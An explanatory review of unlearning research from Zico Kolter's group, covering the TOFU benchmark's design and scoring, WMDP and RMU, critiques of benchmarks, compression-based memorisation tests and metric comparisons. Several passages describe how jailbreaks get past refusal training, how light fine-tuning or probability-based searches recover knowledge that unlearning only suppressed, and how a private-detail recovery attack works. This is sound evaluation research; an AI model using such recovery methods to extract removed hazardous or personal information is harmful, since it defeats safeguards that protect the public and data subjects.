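# Zico Kolter's research on unlearning in language models, including the TOFU benchmark

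## What unlearning is for and what would count as success

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds particular information it learned. Researchers first took it up for privacy, since a person might ask a company to delete their data after a model had already learned from it. Later, researchers also applied it to safety, aiming to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both uses require a way to tell whether the information is gone, and checking that a model has stopped repeating a fact is not enough, because the model can still retain it.

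Zico Kolter, a professor whom Carnegie Mellon University chose to lead its Machine Learning Department, is the senior author of a series of papers on unlearning that began in 2024 with TOFU, a widely used benchmark. His students and collaborators led the papers, so the findings are joint results. As of September 2026, he also chaired the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

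### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that it uses to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the texts in the training data become more probable. Whatever the model can recall about a person or a virus depends on many weights at once, and those weights also support other knowledge, so a developer has no separate record of a fact to find and delete.

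Training a new model without the unwanted texts would remove their influence completely, but it is expensive, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from that problem. Language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it is hard even to establish what the training texts contain. A company that received deletion requests every month would have to retrain its model every month. Most unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

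The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should remain. The original model has been trained on the forget set, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. Researchers with enough resources also train a retain model on the retain set but not the forget set. They use it for comparison because it shows how a model responds without that training. When asked about a person who was not in its training data, it may guess, and some of its guesses will be right.

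### Exact, approximate and heuristic success

The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which requires the method to give the same result as retraining without the forget set. Because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random, "the same result" means that both procedures are equally likely to produce any given model.

Approximate unlearning relaxes this and asks for statistical closeness. The usual formal version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires that for every set S of possible models

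P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retain model is in S) + δ,

and that the inequality also hold with the two models exchanged. When both numbers are zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning. As they grow, an observer has a better chance of telling the unlearned model from one that never saw the data.

Maini and colleagues note that this kind of condition is hard to verify after the fact. They cite a proof that in certain scenarios no audit can establish that unlearning took place, even with the full training record. Their benchmark instead uses a more practical test, a statistical comparison between the answers that an unlearned model favours and those that a retain model favours.

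The third standard is heuristic and requires only that the model no longer produce the content when asked for it. This needs no retain model, so it is the natural choice for models that are too expensive to train twice. But a model can easily pass while still retaining the information. One that has learned to answer "I don't know" to every question about a person will pass, even if its weights still hold the answers. So will one that no longer answers the test questions as worded but still answers them when they are rephrased.

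### Why privacy and safety need different tests

European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues' typical case is a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. A retain model is the right standard for this case, because the request concerns identifiable documents and the person can hardly ask for more than a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. It is unclear what forgetting would mean for a former president, who appears in all kinds of documents.

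For this reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues consider privacy the most viable application of unlearning (*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2025). They also note that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while the available checks give only probabilistic assurance.

When unlearning is meant for safety, the developer wants to remove a whole subject, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, and the forget set is only a sample of the texts that teach it. A model retrained without that sample might well have learned the same things from other texts, so matching a retain model would prove little. An unlearned model that answered questions about dangerous viruses with nonsense would also look nothing like a retain model, yet it would be useless to an attacker. Unlearning for safety succeeds if a determined person can't extract the knowledge. This standard is heuristic,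 and applying it properly requires a tester who actively tries to extract that knowledge.

### The safety case and its premises

Developers' main protection against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. This training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals and extract it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would prevent this, because jailbreaks cannot extract knowledge that a model does not have. Leaving hazardous texts out of the original training data is an alternative, but they observe that an adversary may add the information later by fine-tuning.

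How far the argument applies depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers, and lets customers use or fine-tune the model only through an interface, can run unlearning after each fine-tuning, before the model answers anyone, to remove any hazardous knowledge that the fine-tuning brought back. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded it. Unlearning before release would stop people from misusing the model as released, but lasting protection would require the removal to survive their fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say that their work does not address that threat.

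Even for a model behind an interface, the case for unlearning depends on three premises. The method must remove the knowledge from the weights, not just put it out of reach of ordinary questions. It must preserve useful knowledge, or legitimate users lose too much. And the model must be unable to recover the material, either by inferring it from the harmless knowledge that remains or by looking it up.

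### WMDP and RMU

Researchers needed a benchmark to make progress, but a public list of questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, was an attempt to avoid this problem. A consortium of academics and technical consultants, prominently including the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wrote 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry at a cost of more than $200,000. Kolter did not co-author the benchmark.

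The questions are a proxy because they cover the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, and neighbouring topics, rather than the knowledge itself. For instance, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible stands in for the design of new ones. Experts removed questions they judged too sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't conclude from a high score that it could help, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows. To check the proxy, they kept back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair support for the proxy in biology, but the check didn't cover the other two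 fields.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as text passes through its successive layers. RMU picks one layer and fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss, a quantity that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss has two terms:

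- The forget term is the average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text. Here h′(t) is the activation in the model undergoing unlearning, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c is a number that sets how large the activations should become. Minimising this term drives the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, which the later layers struggle to process.
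- The retain term is the average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text, where h(t) is the activation in the original model. Minimising it keeps the model's processing of everything else close to what it was.

The total loss is the forget term plus the retain term weighted by α. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. The team used biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as ordinary text. The method does not train on the test questions, so any fall in the score must come from generalisation across the subject.

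The table shows Li and colleagues' first results, reported in 2024, for three open-weight models. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is used here to measure the knowledge that remains after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
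| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a large improvement by the heuristic standard. The three older methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage to the model's general ability. The best of them at removing biology knowledge still left biology accuracy at 43.8%, and it lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.2%.

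A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, so Li and colleagues ran two more tests. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer off the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of text that will force an answer. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but was still producing gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. This second test is thin evidence because it used just one prompt from each of two subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a method changing three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it, and other groups soon recovered such knowledge with light fine-tuning.

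### The dual-use objection

Barez and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would fall short as a way of controlling what a model can do, because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A security professional needs the details of a software vulnerability as much as an intruder does, so whether those details are dangerous depends on who is asking. Removing knowledge of a class of vulnerability can also weaken a model's own safeguards, because the model may then fail to recognise and avoid it in new settings.

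This challenges the premise that useful knowledge survives, and RMU's own results are evidence against it. The overall MMLU score hardly changed, but accuracy on the exam's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. Li and colleagues reported this as a fault to fix, and they chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss. They propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security testers. This is a reasonable answer for a company that controls access, though the company must still verify who those users are and what they intend. It doesn't help with an open-weight model, because everyone downloads the same version.

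Another part of the objection is that a model may be able to reconstruct what it has unlearned. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which can be as local as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many facts and skills. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis might reconstruct it from the general chemistry it retains, or assemble a software exploit from basic programming concepts. Vetting users doesn't prevent this, because the public version also retains the harmless knowledge needed for the reconstruction. These examples are hypothetical, however, and Barez and colleagues don't measure how often a model manages such a reconstruction. The problem should become a greater concern as models get better at reasoning.

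The last premise, that the model cannot look the material up, has had less attention. WMDP tests what a model can answer from its weights alone. But Li and colleagues describe some of the biology it covers, including protocols for reconstructing viruses, as mostly accessible to a low-skilled person through routine online sources. A model with a search tool could retrieve that material even if a developer had completely removed it from the weights.

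## Running the TOFU task and scoring the result

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, makes it practical to train a retain model because the task is small and a model learns its facts only during fine-tuning. A researcher fine-tunes a model on facts about 200 invented authors, uses an unlearning method to remove what it learned about some of them, and compares the result with the retain model, which learned only about the rest. *K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists TOFU as one of three benchmarks that dominate unlearning evaluation.

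### Why the authors are invented

A real person may appear anywhere in a model's pretraining web text. If the model still answers a question about that person correctly after unlearning, a tester can't tell whether the method failed or the model learned the fact from a page outside the forget set. Invented people remove this doubt because the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning texts.

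Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each author. With only a general prompt, GPT-4 produced authors who were too similar. In a trial set of 50, most birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, and the book titles kept repeating words such as "echoes", "tides" and "whispers". Another language model might guess such details without having read the biography, and a lucky guess would look like a failure to forget. The team therefore specified attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt. According to the project's website, they picked these at random from lists that GPT-4 had also written. For the book titles, they took keywords from real books listed on Goodreads.

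### Teaching the facts and setting the task

The team fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. The model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the preceding answer tokens, and the loss for one pair is the average of −log P(token) over the answer's tokens.

To check that the models had learned the material, the team used ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi-1.5's from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores before fine-tuning were well above zero because a wrong answer can still share many words, such as the author's name, with the right one.

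The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the others. These forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. The same procedure produced every biography, so a method must distinguish the forgotten authors from others who closely resemble them, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out. The rules also require computation to grow in proportion to the forget set, which excludes retraining.

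### Four baseline methods

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, all of which fine-tune the original model. Below, L(F) is the average loss on the forget set and L(R) is the average loss on the retain set. To stay within the limit on computation, methods that use the retain set draw no more examples from it than from the forget set.

- Gradient ascent maximises L(F). Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable, and this method runs the same procedure in reverse.
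- Gradient difference minimises −L(F) + L(R), so it pushes the forget set's answers down while continuing to train on the retain set's.
- KL minimisation minimises −L(F) + K. Here K is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model's next-token predictions on the retain set and the current model's. It ties the model to its earlier predictions, where gradient difference ties it to the correct answers.
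- Preference optimisation minimises L(R) + L(F_idk), where F_idk contains the forget set's questions paired with one of 100 versions of "I don't know". Unlike the other three, it never directly lowers the probability of the old answers.

### Scoring what the model still knows

The benchmark has three measures of how well a model knows an answer. The first is the probability of the correct answer a given the question q. Long answers are less probable because they contain more tokens, so the benchmark uses P(a|q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens. For questions about the real world, it instead divides the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the answer choices. The second measure is ROUGE, which shows whether the text the model writes has deteriorated.

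The third is the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a correct one:

R = [average of P(â|q)^(1/|â|) over five wrong answers â] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a reworded version of the correct answer, used because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. For example, one question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reworded answer gives historical fiction as her primary genre, and a wrong answer puts romance in the same sentence. If the adjusted probability is, say, 0.60 for the reworded answer and averages 0.15 for the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model with no information about the author would usually have a ratio nearer 1.

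Model utility combines these three measures on three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and general world facts. The sets are increasingly distant from the forget set, so they show how far any damage spreads. On these sets, the team replaces the truth ratio, R, with 1 − R, or with zero if R exceeds 1, so that a higher number is always better. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, or nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

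A single very low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. For example, if eight of the nine scores are 0.9 and the last is 0.05, the ordinary mean is still 0.81, but the harmonic mean is about 0.31.

### Scoring how well it has forgotten

Forget quality comes from a comparison with the retain model. For every question in the forget set, the tester computes the truth ratio under the unlearned model and again under the retain model, which gives two collections of numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

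D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|,

where F_U(x) is the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) is the same share for the retain model. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. Below the conventional threshold of 0.05, the test can tell the two models apart, and Maini and colleagues count that as poor unlearning.

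TOFU uses the truth ratio for this test because raw probabilities can differ even between two retain models trained with different random seeds. The method also requires only one retain model, whereas a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which would be impractical with large language models.

The drawback of a p-value is that it depends on the number of questions. With n questions in each collection, the test detects a difference at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is about 0.10 with 400 questions and about 0.30 with 40. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality as 2·exp(−nD²). By this approximation, a D of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400.

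The effect also appears in the benchmark's own checks, where the Llama-2-7B model before any unlearning scores about 0.0005 on the 1% split and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, although it was trained on both groups of authors. Forget quality can therefore rank methods on one split, but it can't show that a method works better on small forget sets than on large ones. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that extends unlearning to images, replaces the p-value with a direct measure of distance between the distributions.

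A low score also doesn't prove that knowledge remains. Maini and colleagues compared their retain models with a Llama-2-7B that had not been trained on any of the 200 authors. It scored 0.0031 on the 10% split and 0.03 on the 5% split, both below the threshold, even though it had nothing to forget. This is probably because the retain model has learned from thousands of other pairs what an answer in this dataset looks like. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retain model, and not knowing the forgotten authors is only part of that resemblance.

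### What the baselines achieved in 2024

None of the four methods succeeded. On the 1% split, utility held up fairly well, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. The scores stayed below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. Doubling the training to ten passes didn't raise Phi-1.5 to 0.05 either. With only 40 questions, the test detects only large differences, so these low scores are a clear failure.

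On the larger splits, some models reached high forget quality but became unusable. Some began to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the unlearning method also trained on the retain set. When asked about an invented author's future plans, a model unlearned with KL minimisation began a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, ROUGE fell sharply on both the forget set and the retain set. It fell less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. They call this knowledge entanglement. They point out that machine learning methods are designed to generalise, while unlearning one person requires a change that doesn't. Removing invented biographies can therefore also lead a model to answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

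Part of the trouble lay in gradient ascent itself, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explained. Its loss has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing just as hard on answers that the model has already lost, until the whole model breaks down. Their method, NPO, instead minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (P(a|q) / P₀(a|q))^β),

where P₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. Once an answer has become much less probable than it was originally, this expression is close to zero and the push fades. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues obtained reasonable results on TOFU even when forgetting half of the authors, so the failures of 2024 say more about those baselines than about what is possible. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*,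 a toolkit that Kolter co-authored, later ranked a related method, SimNPO, first of eight.

### When gibberish scores well

Maini and colleagues concede that a broken model can score high on forget quality. A model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can look like those of a retain model, which was never trained on data about the author.

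Forget quality means little without utility, so the benchmark reports both. A model that produces gibberish everywhere has very low ROUGE scores on the retain set and on real authors, and even one such score makes utility low because utility is a harmonic mean.

The problem may also be narrower than the concession suggests, because a damaged model seems to pass only at certain stages of its decline. A Llama-2-7B with entirely random weights had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, no better than the original model. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent improved forget quality only briefly before it dropped again.

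Utility can't reveal every misleading score, because it isn't measured on the forget set. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still reproduced forget-set answers word for word after its forget quality had improved greatly, though that score remained far below 0.05.

### What TOFU leaves out

The most important omission is knowledge from pretraining. TOFU tests the removal of facts that a model learned recently, from a few thousand short texts in a single format. Maini and colleagues chose this design because it makes training a retain model practical, but success on TOFU doesn't show that a method could remove facts that appeared in many forms across the web during pretraining.

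The benchmark also provides a complete forget set and a matching retain set. A company that received a deletion request would first have to find every text about the person and then choose suitable texts to protect. TOFU tests only the removal after those steps. The task is always to forget everything about a person, so it doesn't cover a request to remove a single fact. It also doesn't cover unlearning a behaviour, such as producing toxic text, which the team left to research on alignment, the effort to make models act in line with human values.

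Maini and colleagues nevertheless end by comparing unlearning with alignment training. In 2023, Andy Zou, Kolter and colleagues had shown that jailbreaks could get past refusal training, which is one kind of alignment training. Maini and colleagues see both as failing in the same way, changing the output for particular prompts but leaving the underlying information or behaviour in place. TOFU's results only partly support this. The baseline unlearning methods either left the model detectably different from the retain model or badly damaged it, and neither result establishes that the facts could still be extracted. The evidence that alignment training is shallow comes from the earlier jailbreaks, so the comparison is best taken as a hypothesis about why both kinds of training fail.

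### Overfitting to the benchmark's questions

TOFU's questions are public and fixed, so researchers can design methods around them. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), another group at Carnegie Mellon, make this point in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

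To show how little such a result can mean, they "solved" TOFU without unlearning anything. Almost every question-answer pair contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's response for the names of the forgotten authors and replaces the response with a refusal if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget-set question on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% on the 10% split, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It left every retain-set answer intact. The model's weights still held all the forget-set information, and a question that identified an author without the name could get past the filter if the response didn't name the author either.

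Thaker and colleagues also combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A retain model answered the second correctly and made up an answer to the first, as it should. A model unlearned by preference optimisation refused both. In a follow-up, *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) used the 10% split to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retained question survived. NPO's ROUGE score fell from 0.52 when they asked the question alone to 0.30 when they paired it. Gradient ascent's score barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31, but it had already lost most of the answer. They give no paired score for the original model, so some of NPO's fall may come from the harder format.

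Maini and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that a method might change a model's output only around a particular query, and they excluded approaches that use the prompt without changing the weights, because these give no real privacy. The name filter falls outside the task for the same reason. It also doesn't get a high forget quality, because it reduces the probability of every answer containing the name to zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against simple accuracy on the forget set than against TOFU's main score.

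The stated limitations don't address the remaining problems. The truth ratio uses reworded answers, but the questions are the same ones the model trained on, and each concerns a single author. TOFU also has no hidden question set to expose methods tailored to those questions. Thaker and colleagues recommend adding unseen question formats to catch such methods. They also recommend keeping TOFU's basic design, in which a model learns the unwanted facts by fine-tuning, because it allows comparison with a real retain model.

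## Choosing a test that shows whether knowledge remains

A model can score low on a fact that it still retains after unlearning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied NPO to TOFU's 10% split and then asked in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes. The unlearned model's answer, "She mainly writes in English", was correct, but the ROUGE score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, because both measures depend on the original wording. Li and colleagues explain that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others. Close paraphrases, which were already likely, tend to gain the most.

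A correct answer doesn't prove that knowledge remains, either. The model may have guessed, which is easy when the answer is "English." *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that even TOFU's retain model, which was not trained on the forget set, often answers forget-set questions correctly, including some that look hard to guess. A good test must detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers, without counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Kolter's group proposed one such test in 2024 and built a way to evaluate such tests in 2025.

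### Compression as evidence of storage

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio, or ACR, as

ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where y is a text, x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly that text, and the bars count tokens. An automated search finds the short prompt. If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4. If the shortest prompt has 25 tokens, the ratio is 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised when its ratio exceeds 1.

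A long prompt could contain the text and an instruction to repeat it, so getting the text back would not show whether the model already knew it. A prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it, so the model's weights must supply the rest.

But ordinary language is partly predictable, so a model might also compress sentences it had never seen. To check, the team tested Pythia models, whose training data is public, on 100 random token sequences and on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text it had to reproduce in either group. By contrast, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotes.

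These checks make a high ratio good evidence that the model has stored the text, but a low ratio is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the search may miss the shortest prompt. ACR also depends on exact wording. When ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotes, the share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%. A model could therefore store a fact well even if a particular sentence stating it has a low ratio.

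### ACR on three attempts at unlearning

The first attempt used only an instruction, placed before the user's request, that told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes. The model refused to give one, but the search then found a few extra tokens that made it produce the quote anyway, only slightly more than it had needed without the instruction. Across five quotes, the instruction seemed to make compression slightly harder, but every ratio stayed above 1. This is the right result, since an instruction can't remove anything from the weights.

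Kolter's team fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the data. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any forget-set answer exactly, yet a considerable share of those answers was still compressible. After 20 steps, the team asked what the parents of the invented author Hina Ameen did for a living. The model fluently named an environmental scientist and an architect, so a user would have concluded that it had forgotten the true answer, an estate agent and a doctor.

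This experiment lacks a comparison with a retain model, which is fine-tuned only on the other authors. TOFU's answers resemble one another, so a retain model might also compress some answers it had never seen. The checks on random strings and news don't rule this out, because the Pythia models had not been fine-tuned this way.

The third attempt concerned knowledge from pretraining, which TOFU does not test. In 2023, the Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model to forget Harry Potter. Schwarzschild and colleagues elicited 57% of Harry Potter-related answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. The unlearned model also answered questions about the books correctly in Russian, and it still tended to assign higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones. Together, these three results make it fairly clear that most of the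 knowledge had survived.

### Testing the tests

By 2025, researchers had many competing measures and no agreed way to choose between them. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues graded 12 of them, not including ACR, using TOFU's 10% split and a Llama model with about one billion parameters. They reworded the questions so that a model could not score well just by recognising the ones it had trained on.

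Their first criterion, faithfulness, is whether a measure separates models with knowledge of the facts from models without it. The team trained 30 models on the forget-set facts, presented as the original answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, including some on similar material such as wrong answers or celebrity biographies. The faithfulness score is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher on the measure than one from the second, so it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

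None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so faithfulness doesn't show whether a measure can detect knowledge that a method has suppressed. The second criterion, robustness, comes closer. It uses about 400 unlearned models from eight methods, and excludes any that lost more than 20% of their utility or that still seemed to know the facts according to the measure under examination. The team then changed the remaining models in two ways:

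- They compressed each model by storing its weights in 4 bits. Compression can't add knowledge, so a rise in the score suggests that the measure had missed something. The robustness score is the value before compression divided by the value after it, capped at 1.
- They fine-tuned each model on the forget set for one pass, a procedure called relearning. This teaches the facts again, so even a retain model improves. The robustness score is the retain model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, also capped at 1. If the unlearned model gains twice as much, the score is 0.5.

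Robustness is the harmonic mean of these two scores, and the overall grade is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The table shows half of the measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | 4-bit compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
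| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength came first. To compute it, a tester finds the shortest beginning of the correct answer that, given along with the question, lets the model complete the rest exactly. The score is one minus the share of the answer that the tester supplied. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Like ACR, this measures how little help the model needs, but it doesn't require a search for unusual prompts.

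Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones. It can overstate how much knowledge remains in a model. *Forget What Comes Next* illustrates this with a simplified nine-token answer about an author's parents, a florist and a game developer. A model that fails to predict only "florist", "game" and "developer" has lost every fact in the sentence, but it still scores 0.67 because it predicts the other six tokens, such as "was" and "a".

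The truth ratio separated informed from uninformed models better than the other measures, but it did poorly on relearning. Many models that seemed by this measure to have unlearned the facts regained them faster than the retain model learned them. This matters for TOFU because forget quality is computed from truth ratios, although Dorna and colleagues did not evaluate forget quality itself.

A measure needs faithfulness as well as robustness, because one that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust. The probability of a reworded answer therefore ranks well below extraction strength, despite scoring 0.98 on relearning. The grades come from one small model and one benchmark, and Dorna and colleagues say that other settings need testing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since adapted both criteria to models that process images as well as text.

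### Why the ranking of methods changes

Dorna and colleagues also used TOFU to compare eight unlearning methods, with 27 tuning trials for each. They scored every method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility, then combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. The forgetting score is based on four measures, including extraction strength and the truth ratio, and is higher when less knowledge remains. The privacy score is based on membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. This score is high when membership inference gives similar results for the unlearned model and the retain model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish.

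| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retain model's forgetting score is only 0.31, although it was never trained on the forgotten authors, because it can still predict much of the wording. Gradient difference's 0.97 is far higher than a lack of training on those authors would produce. If a model assigns one person's biography a much lower probability than similar biographies that weren't in its training data, an observer can infer that someone tried to remove it. Forgetting too much therefore fails a deletion request just as forgetting too little does, because in both cases the model still carries a trace of the person's data.

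The ranking of methods depends heavily on whether privacy is included. When Dorna and colleagues left it out, gradient difference moved from last place to first, with a score of 0.87. SimNPO would score about 0.48 on forgetting and utility alone. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge might prefer the ranking without privacy, because it doesn't reward resemblance to a retain model. But suppressing an answer too strongly can make it easier to recover, as the work on private information below shows.

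Chance also affects how the methods rank. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) repeated TOFU's 1% task with models trained from five random seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality and utility varied across nearly their full possible range. The gap between SimNPO (0.53) and RMU (0.52) is too small to mean much.

*Forget What Comes Next* compares the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, using about 2,400 settings across its methods and benchmarks, to avoid depending on one chosen model per method. This exposed another flaw in TOFU. Its utility test includes retain-set answers that NPO and a method called UNDIAL continued to train on, so both ended with higher utility than the original model.

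Models with similar benchmark scores can also behave very differently. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to forget subjects from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. They varied what the training rewarded and then examined the models' answers to separate questions. In one comparison of three-billion-parameter models, a reward for refusing lowered the median forget-set score by 0.26, while a reward that penalised refusal lowered it by 0.22. Models trained with the first reward refused or avoided almost every separate question. Those trained with the second usually gave a helpful answer about the broader topic, but their median leakage rate was 45%.

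### Private details in the output probabilities

Recovery is easier to measure for a detail with one correct value, such as a postcode, than for a biography, which can be partly right. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) created 400 fictitious people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They wrote four differently worded questions about each detail, 6,400 question-answer pairs in all, and fine-tuned two open-weight models until both reproduced every answer. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected details.

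Their test assumes access to the model's output probabilities. The tester supplies the question and the answer up to the missing detail, and considers only characters that fit the detail's format. A Canadian postcode, for example, alternates between letters and digits. At each position, the tester picks the character to which the model assigns the *lowest* probability, because gradient ascent or one of its variants may only have moved the correct answer from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom.

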